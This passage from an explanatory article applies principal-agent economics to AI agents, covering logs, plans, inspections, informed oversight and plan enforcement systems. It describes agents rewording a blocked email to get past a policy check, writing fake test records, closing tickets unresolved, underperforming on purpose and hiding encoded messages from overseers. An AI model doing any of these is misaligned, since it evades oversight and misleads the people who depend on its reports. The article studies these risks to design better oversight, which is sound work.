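# Requiring Plans, Partial Results and Logs from AI Agents to Reveal Hidden Actions

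## Hidden actions in work delegated to AI agents

An AI agent is a computer system built around a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching files, running code, querying databases and sending messages. Whoever delegates a task usually sees the result but little of what the agent did to produce it. Economists have studied the same situation among people since the 1970s as the principal-agent problem, and computer scientists and lawyers now apply the theory to AI. One remedy, also used with human workers, is to require something besides the finished work, such as a plan, a partial result, written reasoning, a log of actions or a report. How much this reveals depends on what the agent did unobserved and on who produces the required output.

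### Terms and an example

The *principal* is the person, organisation or supervising AI that delegates a task and bears the consequences. The *agent* is the AI system that carries it out. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the maker of the Claude models, defines an agent by its tools, because it acts through them. A language model alone only produces text. To act, it needs a *harness*, the software around the model that passes it context, executes its requests and can record them. Each request is a *tool call*, in which the model names a function, such as "send email", and fills in the recipient and the text. The harness then runs the function and returns the result.

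An agent's *trajectory* is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome. If an agent ends a run by writing that it has booked a flight, that message is part of the trajectory, while the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

A *hidden action* is something the agent does or fails to do after delegation that the principal does not observe. The following case, adapted from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), contains several. An account manager asks an agent to write to a customer. The agent reads customer records and drafts an email. A policy check, a program that screens outgoing messages, blocks the draft. The agent rewrites it, a colleague on duty approves the new version, and the agent sends it, but the account manager sees only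 the words "email sent".

The next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have. The agent may have removed the sensitive detail after the block, or rephrased it until the check no longer caught it. It may or may not have mentioned the block when it asked for approval. As Nian and colleagues point out, without a record of the blocked attempt, an investigator cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy, even with records of both the database query and the sent email.

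### Hidden action, hidden information and plain oversight

According to Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, a delegation problem interests economists when it meets two conditions. The principal cannot directly observe the agent's action, and the action affects the outcome but does not completely determine it. If it did, the principal could infer the action from the outcome. The email case meets both conditions, since an agent can produce a harmless-looking email whether it worked carefully or copied half the customer database into a scratch file along the way.

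Arrow distinguishes hidden action from hidden information, where the agent has observed something the principal has not. The principal may then see the action and still be unable to judge it. For example, the account manager could see the email go out without knowing that the customer's record asks for contact by telephone only. Much of the literature calls hidden action "moral hazard" and hidden information "adverse selection". Arrow remarks that both terms come from insurance and strictly fit only special cases, such as fire insurance making owners less careful, or life insurance at a single price appealing most to people who expect to die young.

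With AI agents, adverse selection usually means private information about the agent's type. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) use the moment of delegation to separate hidden information from hidden actions. A disposition to work around policy checks is hidden information before the agent gets the job, while rewording the blocked email to get past the check is a hidden action afterwards. They concede that the line is less clear than in the textbook case because no contract marks the moment, and suggest the model's public release as the nearest equivalent. Screening and testing address the agent's type, while monitoring or feedback on outcomes addresses its actions. Required outputs are a form of monitoring, so a clean log of one run is weak evidence about how the same agent would behave in another.

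Neither term covers a mistake that the principal could have seen but overlooked. If the email greets the customer by the wrong name and the account manager never opens the copy, the agent hid nothing, and requiring another output would only give the manager more to leave unread. But an agent that queries the wrong customer's record during the run, out of the principal's sight, has taken a hidden action even though the mistake was unintentional.

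### Motive, competence and the duty to disclose

The economic theory assumes an agent with interests of its own, which AI agents may not have. In *Governing AI Agents*, a law review article that applies the economics and common law of agency to AI, Kolt (2026) argues that problems with human agents typically stem from motivation, while those with AI agents often stem from a lack of competence. A customer service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar situation lacks ability, so a financial incentive would not fix the problem. Kolt does not rule out motive, and cites limited but growing evidence of self-interested behaviour and of models that deceive users.

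Sometimes a business clearly stands to gain from the hidden action. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models an agent that chooses which language model to run and how much computation to spend, while the principal sees only the final output. If the bill depends on the computation, whoever is paid has a reason to make choices that are bad for the principal.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether models shirk where the theory predicts it. In the game, each agent faces a choice with one hidden unsafe option, which only its partner can uncover. To do so the partner must pay a fee *k* and give up a reward of 0.35 from its own work. In the version that isolates the incentive, a successful warning is worth 1 to the team, and the agent that paid for it receives a share α. Paying is therefore worth it to that agent only when

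α > 0.35 + *k*.

With a fee of 0.10, it needs a 45% share, although the team gains even if the share is zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra all switched from not paying to paying near the predicted point, with average errors between 0.013 and 0.030. Anthropic's Fable 5 did not, and paid in 97.9% of the decisions where it stood to lose. Opus paid in 46.3% of such decisions, despite its small average error. Both models had ranked the payoffs correctly, and in their written rationales they sometimes put the partner's safety first. Because payoffs are explicit in the game but not in office work, the result is better evidence that some models can act like the textbook agent than of how often they do.

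The common law addresses hidden action by requiring agents to disclose information regardless of their motive. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American agency law, requires an agent to make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that it knows or should know, if the principal would want them or they are material to the agent's duties. Kolt adds that the agent must disclose its own breaches and bears the burden of showing that it disclosed enough. A human assistant who ran into the policy check would probably have to mention it.

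This duty does not bind an AI system directly, because the Restatement reserves the role of agent for people, organisations and governments. Kolt sees a deeper difficulty in the duty's dependence on what the agent "knows". It is unclear how to determine what an AI agent knows or should know, and whether it communicates that accurately is an open scientific question. Required outputs avoid part of this problem, since a rule that every blocked email must appear in a log does not refer to what anyone knows.

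### Why the principal does not simply watch

If the worry is unobserved conduct, the principal could observe all of it. Rauba and colleagues argue that in practice this will not happen, and they set the argument out in steps:

- Agents receive inputs specific to their task, such as prompts, tool results and retrieved documents, and nothing shares these automatically with the principal.
- To inform the principal fully, a system would have to expose every intermediate step of every agent, and the principal would have to process all of it, which is costly.
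- So some relevant facts, about what information an agent had and what it did with it, escape the principal's direct observation at the time.

The argument relies on an unstated assumption that the principal will decide that observing these facts is not worth it. It also establishes only that facts go unobserved, which is harmless as long as the agent is competent and shares the principal's goals. To explain the harm, Rauba and colleagues add a conflict of goals, and they call the resulting gap between the intended and the actual result "agency loss".

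For a human principal, the main obstacle to checking an agent's work is time. Delegating a task is pointless if checking the work takes longer than doing it, and the tasks keep getting longer. In January 2026, Rauba and colleagues put the length of task a model could complete alone at about five hours of human work, up from half an hour a year earlier. They add that part of a model's computation never appears in readable form, and that the reasoning it writes down may not reflect what drove its decision.

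Usage data partly support the point about time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user to approve each action by default. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Among customers who build their own software on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic attributes this partly to step-by-step approval becoming less practical as the number of steps grows. The programmer Simon Willison calls the problem confirmation fatigue, and does not believe that asking people to click "OK" every few steps leads to safe behaviour.

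However, experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often than newcomers did, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they were still watching its work even though they no longer approved every action. All these figures come from one company in late 2025 and early 2026. Those on approval and interruption come from a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software, so they may not apply to an agent that writes to customers.

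Reviewing only the actions that nobody can undo would take less work. Anthropic classed just 0.8% of tool calls as apparently irreversible, giving an email to a customer as an example. But this policy would have achieved little in the account manager's case. The colleague who approved the second draft was already reviewing the right step. The blocked first draft, which might have changed the colleague's mind, came a few steps earlier, and the policy would not have covered it.

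An AI principal can read for as long as someone pays for the computation, but Rauba and colleagues see it as limited by its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Several agents together can produce more text than one supervisor can hold, and models tend to lose information in long inputs. Current software also withholds information from the supervising agent by design. Anthropic's developer guide *Subagents in the SDK* lists it as a benefit that a subagent's tool calls and their results stay inside the subagent, and that only its final message returns to the parent agent. The parent may then condense that message for the human. If the account manager's assistant had passed the email job to a subagent, "email sent" could have been a summary of a summary. Kolt raises the legal question of whether a subagent should owe disclosure only to the agent that appointed it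 or also to the person behind that agent.

The same guide weakens the premise, however, because the application that runs the agents receives the subagent's messages as a stream, each labeled with the call that started the subagent. A developer can store these messages or pass them to another reader. The blocked draft therefore passes through the harness, even though it never enters the parent agent's context. For an AI principal, capturing the material is fairly easy, but reading and judging it takes more work.

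Rauba and colleagues doubt that technology will close this gap by letting AI supervisors observe their sub-agents completely. Models hold task information in internal states that outsiders cannot readily interpret, and even a full view of those states would not guarantee a correct reading of the agent's intent. Researchers have also proposed methods that let models reason without words. Even if these problems were solved, monitoring would still take resources, and they argue that if it didn't, there would be little reason to delegate.

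This reply is more convincing about an agent's intent than about its actions. An agent has to make a tool call to open a record or send an email, and that call passes through the harness regardless of what happens inside the model. The remark about delegation is also overstated. People delegate to get skill and speed as well as to save attention, and a second AI system might check a log for much less than the original work cost. Kolt considers AI monitors promising but possibly dangerous. They are open to the same risks as the agents they watch, and a failure would spread further the more people rely on them.

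### Sorting what a principal can require

An *intermediate output* is anything the agent or its harness must produce besides the final result. It is worth requiring only if it gives the principal information that they couldn't get from the result. Intermediate outputs differ in who writes them, when they are written, and whether they bind the agent or only describe what it does.

| Output | Who writes it | When | Binds or describes | In the email case |
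|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | Agent | Before the action | Describes, unless the harness refuses steps outside it | "Read this customer's record, draft, ask for approval, send" |
| Partial result | Agent | During the work | Describes, unless the next step has to wait for a check | The first draft |
| Written reasoning | Agent | Before and between actions | Describes | Why the agent changed the wording |
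| Action log | Harness or another system | As each action runs | Describes | The query, the block, the approval, the sending |
| Work report | Agent | After the action | Describes | "Email sent" |

Either the agent or the harness may have written a file named "log", so its authorship is easy to mistake. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) observes that by default the agent writes its own log and nothing else records each action, and that agents often record their own approvals as well. An entry such as "approved by the colleague on duty" would then rest on the agent's word. Such a log is really a work report written in instalments. A log from the harness does not have this weakness, though it can still omit actions or their details, and researchers have measures for both.

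The principal's options depend on when the information arrives. A plan or draft arrives before the email is sent, so someone can still stop it. A work report arrives afterwards, when the principal can only apologise to the customer and try to repair the damage.

An output such as a plan restricts an agent only if the software enforces it. A plan to read one customer's record is just a statement of intention unless the harness rejects queries about anyone else. Anthropic describes a simple restriction of this kind, a subagent for reviewing documents that has tools only for reading and searching, so it cannot alter the files. Approvals also vary in how tightly they restrict an agent. One sample policy in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* requires prior approval from the user that names the recipient and the hash of the attachment, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, so permission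 for one attachment does not extend to another. A colleague who gave this approval for the second email would know its recipient and attachment, but would still not know that the policy check had blocked the first email.

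## When an extra output tells the principal something new

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a bug and run the test suite, a set of automatic checks, before handing over the code. The company sees whether the new code works. Requiring a record of the test run helps only if the record shows something about the testing that the working code doesn't. Economists derived an exact condition for when such extra information helps in 1979, for people working under contracts, and researchers disagree about how much of the surrounding theory applies to AI agents.

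### The informativeness principle

In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) studied a principal whose payoff *x* depends partly on the agent's effort *a* and partly on luck. The principal sees *x* but not *a*, and pays the agent a share of *x*. The agent dislikes both effort and risk. Tying pay closely to *x* encourages effort but exposes the agent's income to luck, so every contract balances encouraging effort against limiting the agent's risk. Both sides could do better if the principal observed *a* directly.

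Now give the principal a second signal *y*, such as a supervisor's note or a test record. Holmström showed that *y* is worthless for the contract exactly when

*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*, *a*).

Here *f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) is the probability (or probability density, for quantities that vary continuously, such as money) of seeing payoff *x* together with signal *y* when the agent's effort is *a*. Both factors depend on the payoff, but only *g* depends on the signal and only *h* depends on effort. So among cases with the same payoff, effort makes no difference to how likely each signal is. Statisticians then call *x* a *sufficient statistic* for the pair, meaning that someone estimating *a* from both numbers could ignore *y* without losing any information.

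When the equation fails, *y* is *informative*, and some contract based on both *x* and *y* leaves the principal and the agent better off than the best contract based on *x* alone. Neither a coin toss nor a report that only restates the finished work is informative.

A noisy signal can still be informative and worth including in the contract. It adds randomness to the agent's pay, but the principal can make pay depend on it so slightly that the extra risk is negligible and incentives still improve meaningfully. Holmström concluded that even very casual supervision can benefit both sides, provided it costs nothing.

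A signal can also be useful without describing the agent's conduct. In one of Holmström's examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs, but the machine can also fail because of a component he doesn't control. Knowing which component failed changes how much the principal can infer from the breakdown, so the best contract pays the repairman more when the component outside his control caused it. By the same reasoning, a harness log showing that a database was offline during a run is useful even though it records nothing the agent did.

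The condition applies again each time the principal adds an output. If the principal already has a complete action log, a work report summarising it adds no information about the actions. But if several agents produced a single result together, that result is weak evidence about any one of them, and a separate signal for each may be very useful. Malenfant cites a later theorem by Holmström on such teams. If the members' efforts are hidden and they must divide exactly what they earn, generally no sharing rule gets all of them to work as hard as would be best for the group, so monitoring may be needed.

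The principle does not show how valuable a signal is, and the value may be negligible. A principal restricted to simple contracts, such as a flat commission, may also be unable to use an informative signal. The principle also requires an agent who dislikes risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring an agent who is indifferent to risk, because such an agent can bear all the risk and receive the full reward for effort. Holmström's proof also models the agent's choice through small adjustments in effort. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, examined the principle without that assumption, which is relevant to all-or-nothing choices such as whether to run the tests.

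Holmström's principal also knows what the agent did, because anyone who knows the contract can work out what a rational agent will do under it. The principal therefore uses the signal to set pay, not to discover the facts. Holmström admitted in a footnote that it was "not quite accurate" to describe the principal as inferring the action, but thought the description fitted reasoning in practice. A company that pays its AI agent no wage and doesn't know whether the tests ran cares mainly about inferring what the agent did.

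### A test record in numbers

Suppose the company initially assigns probability 1/2 to the agent having run the tests. The code works with probability 2/3 if the agent ran them and 1/3 if it did not. A test record appears with probability 0.95 if the agent ran the tests and 0.10 if it did not. Given whether the agent ran the tests, the appearance of a record is independent of whether the code works.

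The company starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the code was tested. Working code is twice as likely after testing as without it, so seeing working code raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3. A record is 9.5 times as likely after testing (0.95 divided by 0.10), so seeing one raises the odds to 19 to 1, or 0.95. If the record is missing, the company instead multiplies the 2 to 1 odds by 0.05/0.90, which lowers them to 1 to 9, or 0.10.

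| What the company sees | Belief that the tests ran, if the record is hard to fake | Belief, if the agent can write the record at will |
|---|---|---|
| Working code, nothing else required | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Working code and a record | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Working code and no record | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Broken code and a record | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Broken code and no record | 0.03 | 0.33 |

The right-hand column describes an agent that produces the record equally often whether or not it ran the tests. The ratio is then 1, and the record doesn't change the company's belief from what it was after seeing the code alone. If an agent that skipped the tests writes a record half the time, a record raises the belief that the tests were run only to 0.79, while a missing record still lowers it to 0.17. Fake records weaken the evidence from seeing a record more than the evidence from a missing one.

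A record can be more common after testing and still add nothing to what the outcome already shows. For example, a record that appears exactly when the code works, tested or not, would turn up in 2/3 of the tested cases and 1/3 of the untested ones. A company that treated this record as independent of the outcome would multiply the odds of testing by 2 a second time and reach a belief of 0.80. The correct figure is still 2/3, because the record only repeats the outcome. Holmström's equation rules out this case.

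Whether the record is worth requiring also depends on how the company would use it. A company that releases code only when it is 90% sure the agent tested it would release nothing if all it knew was that the code works. With the record, it would release two thirds of the working code. A company that needs to be only 5% sure would release all working code with or without the record, so it doesn't need the record for that decision.

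### When measuring more makes the work worse

In Holmström's model, an additional signal can't hurt because the principal can always ignore it (Duke University lecture slides, 2025). This holds as long as the agent's behaviour changes only in ways the principal intended, and economists have since found two important exceptions.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) considers agents with several tasks. Its best-known example is paying teachers by test scores, which critics expected to draw effort away from curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The paper mentions a South Carolina teacher who gave students the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to get a better performance rating.

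Their formal example is a contractor remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. Punctuality and these unmeasured qualities draw on the same limited attention. The contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus. If the owner pays even a small bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on punctuality earns money and an hour spent on detail doesn't, so the contractor puts all the attention into punctuality, and a job with no attention to detail is worth nothing to the owner. With a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how the hours are divided and follows the owner's wishes. So a fixed wage is the best of the contracts that pay in proportion to the measure, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

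The result depends on each of those assumptions. If effort on one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive. Running tests probably helps an agent find bugs, so requiring a test record may also improve the code. A long progress report after every step is more likely to take time and context away from the work. The damage also comes from rewarding the measure. A log that the harness writes automatically takes none of the agent's attention and does no harm of this kind until someone scores agents by it.

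Artificial agents can behave this way without a bonus. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to "resolve tickets quickly" and closes them unresolved. Besides weaker rewards, Holmström and Milgrom suggest restricting the competing activities, or splitting the work so that one agent has the tasks that are easy to measure and another has the rest. Holmström's Nobel lecture in economics, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a shift in the same direction, from models concerned narrowly with pay to the wider set of instruments that firms use.

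The other exception concerns agents who want to look competent. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes information about an action's consequences from information about the action itself, and finds that information about the action can backfire. Its numerical example can be adapted to code review. Suppose half of all changes to a program are faulty and half of all reviewers are skilled. A skilled reviewer always recognises a faulty change but can only guess about a sound one, while an unskilled reviewer guesses every time. The reviewers don't know whether they are skilled, and each wants the principal to think well of them.

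If the principal learns only whether a decision was right, reviewers do best by following their own judgement, and they are right 5/8 of the time. If the principal also sees the decision, approving a faulty change proves that a reviewer is unskilled, since a skilled one would have caught the fault. Skilled and unskilled reviewers reject sound changes equally often, so that mistake reveals nothing about skill. Even a reviewer who thinks a change is sound therefore prefers to reject it. Every reviewer ends up making the same decision whatever they think, and they are right only half the time. The principal gets worse decisions and learns nothing about who is skilled.

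Prat's conclusion depends on several conditions:

- The agent works for its reputation, and no long-term contract ties its pay to results.
- The agent is unsure of its own ability. Prat reports that knowing it softens the effect without removing it.
- One judgement is a much better sign of ability than the other. If skilled reviewers wrongly rejected at most a quarter of sound changes, honest reviewing would survive in the example.

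Watching actions becomes safer as the principal observes consequences more reliably, because the result is then likely to expose a reviewer who bluffs. Prat cites as evidence a 1992 finding that American pension funds, whose investors discuss strategy with the managers, did worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at returns. The finding fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

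An AI agent has something like a career if its record decides whether customers keep it or give it wider permissions. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) distinguishes between being able to monitor such an agent and using the results. Better monitoring gives the principal more options, but automatically acting on every result may change how obediently the agent behaves now or give it a reason to underperform on purpose. A company could therefore keep full logs and consult them only after an incident. Prat's analysis suggests it would struggle to keep to this policy, because the principal gains most from looking in exactly the cases where it should have promised not to.

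### Paying for a second look

Reading a log takes time, and hiring an expert costs money. Holmström noted that a principal can save on both by investigating only after bad outcomes, or at random, and still get an informative signal. In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues designed contracts that account for the cost of inspection. In their motivating example, a company buys generated code from an AI service and can't see how capable a model the service used. Compiling the code gives a rough indication almost for free. To learn more, the company has to hire a programmer to inspect the code. The contract states in advance which first results will lead to an inspection and what the company will pay the service after each finding.

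The cost of inspection can cancel the entire gain from careful work. In an example from the paper, careful work costs the agent 1 and brings the principal 2, while careless work costs nothing and brings nothing. The free signal is the same in both cases, but an inspection, which costs 1, reveals whether the agent worked carefully. The two sides would have a surplus of 1 to share if they trusted each other, but without trust the principal has to pay 1 for the inspection and 1 to the agent, which leaves it with nothing.

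Inspecting at random lowers the principal's inspection costs, but it leaves no best contract. The principal could inspect one time in ten and promise 10 whenever an inspection finds careful work. The agent still expects to earn 1, the inspections cost 0.1 on average, and the principal keeps 0.9. Inspecting one time in twenty and promising 20 leaves the principal with more, and the principal can always gain further by inspecting less often and promising a larger reward. Garbuz and colleagues restore a best contract by adding restrictions, for example that the agent never earns more after an inspection than it would have earned without one.

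All of this assumes that the agent wants the money. If the prospect of inspection doesn't change the agent's behavior, checking one run in ten protects the principal in only those runs. Investigating only after bad outcomes also makes little sense when the principal is worried about runs that look fine, as the disclosing email did until the recipient complained.

A cheap record can still help the company decide when to pay for an expensive inspection. Suppose releasing untested code would cost the company *L*, and a thorough inspection would prevent the loss. If the company knows only that the code works, it should pay up to *L*/3 for the inspection, because there is a one in three chance that the agent skipped the tests. The inspection is worth only *L*/20 if there is also a record, and 9*L*/10 if the record is missing.

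### Informed oversight

So far, the principal has been able to understand any output it obtains. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called attention to the case where it can't, which he called the *informed oversight* problem. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Informed oversight* describes an overseer that rewards an agent according to the overseer's own estimate of how good each action is. The agent has a reason to do its best for the overseer only if that estimate is as good as one the agent could make with everything it knows. The estimate can fall short even when the overseer is more intelligent than the agent, because the agent may have had thoughts while choosing the action that the overseer never had.

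For instance, an agent works out a complete solution to a Sudoku that has many solutions, but hands over only a few of the numbers. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but mostly finds other solutions, and so can't tell whether these numbers can be completed into a valid one. If the agent also shows its full solution as an intermediate output, the overseer can easily check it.

In Arbital's other, harder example, the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no secretly encoded messages. An agent that hid a message could prove it, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none. A comment on the entry describes the difficulty as getting an agent to give the reasons why an action is bad when it gains by leaving them out. Many hidden actions resemble the cat picture more than the Sudoku. For example, an agent can show that it ran a test, but it can't easily show that it never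 copied a customer's data somewhere else.

Christiano raised the possibility of having the agent choose an action and an explanation together, and rewarding it with the overseer's rating of the action plus a bonus for how informative the explanation is. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, objected that a good explanation sometimes lowers the rating. The agent then loses reward by explaining well in the cases where the overseer most needs the explanation. According to the comment on Arbital, an agent that picks both may also choose actions because they give it a lot to explain.

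*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a version of this worry that applies even to agents with nothing to hide. It concerns AI agents that do safety research, where many tasks have no clear standard of success and human judgement is systematically flawed. According to the paper, optimisation pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers tend to miss. In the test-record example, training for approval would leave the 0.95 unchanged but raise the 0.10, because it removes the clumsy false records that reviewers catch and leaves the convincing ones. The argument is theoretical, but it gives a reason to distrust an error rate measured before that training.

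### Does the theory apply to AI agents?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* accepts most of classical agency theory, including Jensen and Meckling's 1976 division of agency costs into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the loss that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from the principal's. With an AI agent, that loss remains even if the agent has no selfish interests, because the principal can't write the objective down completely and the agent acts on material the principal never sees, such as a vendor's web page. But the usual remedy of incentive pay "has no purchase" on a language model, which earns no wage. Kolt likewise argues that the theory's conventional solutions work poorly on AI agents.

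Rauba and colleagues argue that more of the economic theory applies to AI agents. They point out that a mechanism, in the economic sense, has one rule that determines which outcomes are possible and another that assigns payments, rewards or penalties. Only the second requires an agent with preferences. A harness that blocks unapproved emails applies the first kind of rule, so it works even if the agent has no preferences. Holmström and Milgrom had already observed that firms rely on such constraints when performance is hard to assess.

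Rauba and colleagues answer the objection that language models may not be rational by saying that developers explicitly train them to optimise an objective, so the assumption of rationality may fit them better than it fits people. This reply is less convincing, because training selects for high scores on past tasks, and the resulting model need not pursue a high score, or any other goal consistently, on a new task. The same paper cites models that acquired goals nobody gave them and notes that custom reward signals have not prevented this, so training does not reliably produce agents that maximise the intended objective.

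One can test whether a particular model responds to incentives, as Malenfant did. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes this responsiveness a condition of design, on the ground that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. It proposes measuring the response, which it calls elasticity, instead of assuming it. For personal agents that work for the same user over weeks, its contract terms include how long the agent keeps the job, how much memory it retains and what reputation it builds. Whether a given model responds to any of these terms is an open question, which the measurement is meant to answer.

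Sometimes there is a wage, because a company sells the agent as a service. A provider that charges per token, the unit of text that models process, may pad the output or secretly run a cheaper model. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* calculates the share of the value the customer must pay before the provider switches to the better model. It fitted its model to six pairs of openly available language models, using mathematics problems and general knowledge questions. When the customer and the provider both used simple learning algorithms, they settled close to the predicted contract. Holmström's principle applies almost as written here, and a trustworthy record of which model ran would be informative. But the incentive acts on the provider, so it gives no assurance about what the model does with the customer's files.

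Training and deployment are the closest things the model has to a wage. A developer can reward runs with honest records and penalise the others, and a customer can stop using an agent whose records prove false. Both usually come too late to affect the current run, since training changes a later version of the model and a cancelled subscription affects future tasks. A record can deter misconduct in the current run only if the model behaves differently because it expects someone to read it. The warnings about distorted effort apply more broadly, whenever training or selection favours whatever scores well, even if the model is not trying to score well.

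The calculation with the test record depends only on how often the record appears when the tests ran and how often it appears when they did not, so it requires no theory of the agent's motives. A company can estimate both frequencies by giving the agent a batch of tasks, having the harness independently note whether the tests ran, and counting the agent's own test records in each group. It should repeat the count after every model update, because an agent trained to satisfy the people who read its records may no longer produce them at the same rates.

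## Plans stated before the agent acts

The principal receives a plan before any other required output. People use the word "plan" for three different things, which expose different kinds of hidden action.

A plan can be a forecast, in which the agent writes down what it expects to do but remains free to change course. In the email case, the forecast might be "read this customer's record, draft, ask for approval, send". If the agent writes down a bad idea, such as searching every customer's record when one would do, the principal can spot it before the agent acts. Afterwards, the principal can compare the forecast with a log to see where the agent did something else.

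The principal, or whoever built the harness, can also put a plan in the agent's prompt as an instruction. The principal's side already knows what is in this plan, so it learns something new only by comparing the plan with a record of the work. That comparison can reveal a step the agent skipped, such as running tests.

Finally, a plan can be a programme that separate software enforces. Once someone has approved the plan, the software refuses any tool call outside it, so an attempt to do something else shows up as a refused call.

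### Approving a plan and its revisions

Claude Code has a plan mode in which, according to Anthropic, the coding agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, but cannot edit the source code until the user approves, except in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. The user can send the plan back, edit it or approve it. When approving it, the user chooses whether to review each edit or let the agent continue in an automatic mode. In that mode, a second model screens the agent's actions and blocks those that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to come from hostile text the agent has read.

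Approval therefore changes what the agent may do without asking, but it does not limit the agent to the planned steps. If the plan lists three files and the agent edits a fourth, the screening model may well allow the edit as part of the request.

Someone has to compare the finished work with the plan later. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for software teams, recommends a plan that names the files to change, the order of work and the tests that will show the changes are correct. The engineer questions the plan until a colleague who never saw the conversation could work from it, then saves the approved version with the code. A reviewer later compares the finished changes with that version. If the work departs from the plan, the team updates the plan in the same commit (the set of changes saved together).

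This would catch the fourth file, but not an action that leaves no trace in the code, such as opening a file of passwords. Because the updated plan is supposed to match the work, a reviewer looking for departures has to go back to the version the engineer originally approved.

Approving one plan takes less attention than approving every action. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found step-by-step approval in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined. They note that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of approval prompts. However, a principal who approves only the initial plan decides before the agent has met obstacles that might change its course.

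One answer is to require approval for changes to the plan as well. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why checking each action separately isn't enough. In its example, an agent diagnosing a failed software release may select an unreviewed version of the program and may direct live traffic to the selected version, but it must not do both without recording a review in between. A checker that looks only at the current action sees the same permitted request to redirect traffic whether or not the review took place. In the unsafe run, the agent has also changed its plan, replacing the original goal with "production responds" and dropping the review.

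In Zhu and Wang's system, the agent must submit every new or changed goal in a structured form, and software checks that the goal stays within the task the principal approved. The software ignores the agent's explanations in ordinary language and rejects any goal outside the approved task before any traffic moves. In tests, the system prevented every forbidden outcome in the 48 cases where the plan had drifted, and completed all 48 harmless counterparts. However, these cases come from a small formal world in which someone has already translated the principal's wishes into conditions a computer can check, and that translation would be the hard part for most office work.

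A simpler version of the rule, requiring approval for any new step, would have helped the account manager. The approved plan had no step for rewriting a blocked email, so the agent would have had to stop when the policy check blocked its draft. The manager would then have learned about the block before the second email went out.

### Enforcing a plan

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks a plan by formal proof before the agent calls any tool. The agent writes the plan in a small programming language, as a set of stages with conditions for moving between them. A program then tries to prove that every tool call will meet the tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every possible path through it obeys the company's policies.

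In the paper's running example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking. The agent plans to look up the booking, check that it is less than 24 hours old and cancel it. The airline's policy also requires checking that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. The program rejects the plan and reports the missing rule, and the agent writes a new plan.

An agent with a correct plan may still break rules by not following it. He et al. measured this on 50 airline tasks by adding one component of the system at a time. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, agents working from unchecked plans broke the rules 13 times. Proving the plans correct and assembling them from pre-checked parts still left 12 violations. Violations fell to zero only when the researchers added a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs and blocks any that would break a rule. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash,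 the counts were 27, 22 and zero.

The full system had no violations in 207 tasks with four models, while the best competing method kept at most 93% of tasks free of violations. These results count only violations of the rules that He and colleagues had turned into formulas, between 24 and 41 for each set of tasks, so a harmful action that no formula covers would pass. The researchers corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results.

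The monitor enforces the policies but lets the agent take unplanned steps that break no rule. Soteria also offers a strict mode, which allows only the next steps in the plan. Suppose the customer asks the agent to cancel one booking and look up another, but the plan covers only the cancellation. Strict mode blocks the lookup, even though it is harmless. It likewise blocks an agent that tries to cancel without checking for flights already taken. The principal sees every attempted departure from the plan but has to work out which ones matter. The results above come from the more permissive mode, so they don't show how often strict mode would block useful work.

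Even a strictly enforced plan can give the agent discretion within a step. For instance, a Soteria plan can leave the choice of suitable flights to the model and check only that they have enough seats. An agent that carelessly chose the most expensive flights would still have followed the plan exactly.

### Measuring whether agents follow instructions

Most agents work without enforcement, from a plan in their prompt. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured how closely programming agents follow such a plan when they fix bugs. The standard plan has four phases: navigate the code to find the bug, reproduce it with a new test that fails, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. A program labels each action with the phase it belongs to, and the compliance score combines three numbers:

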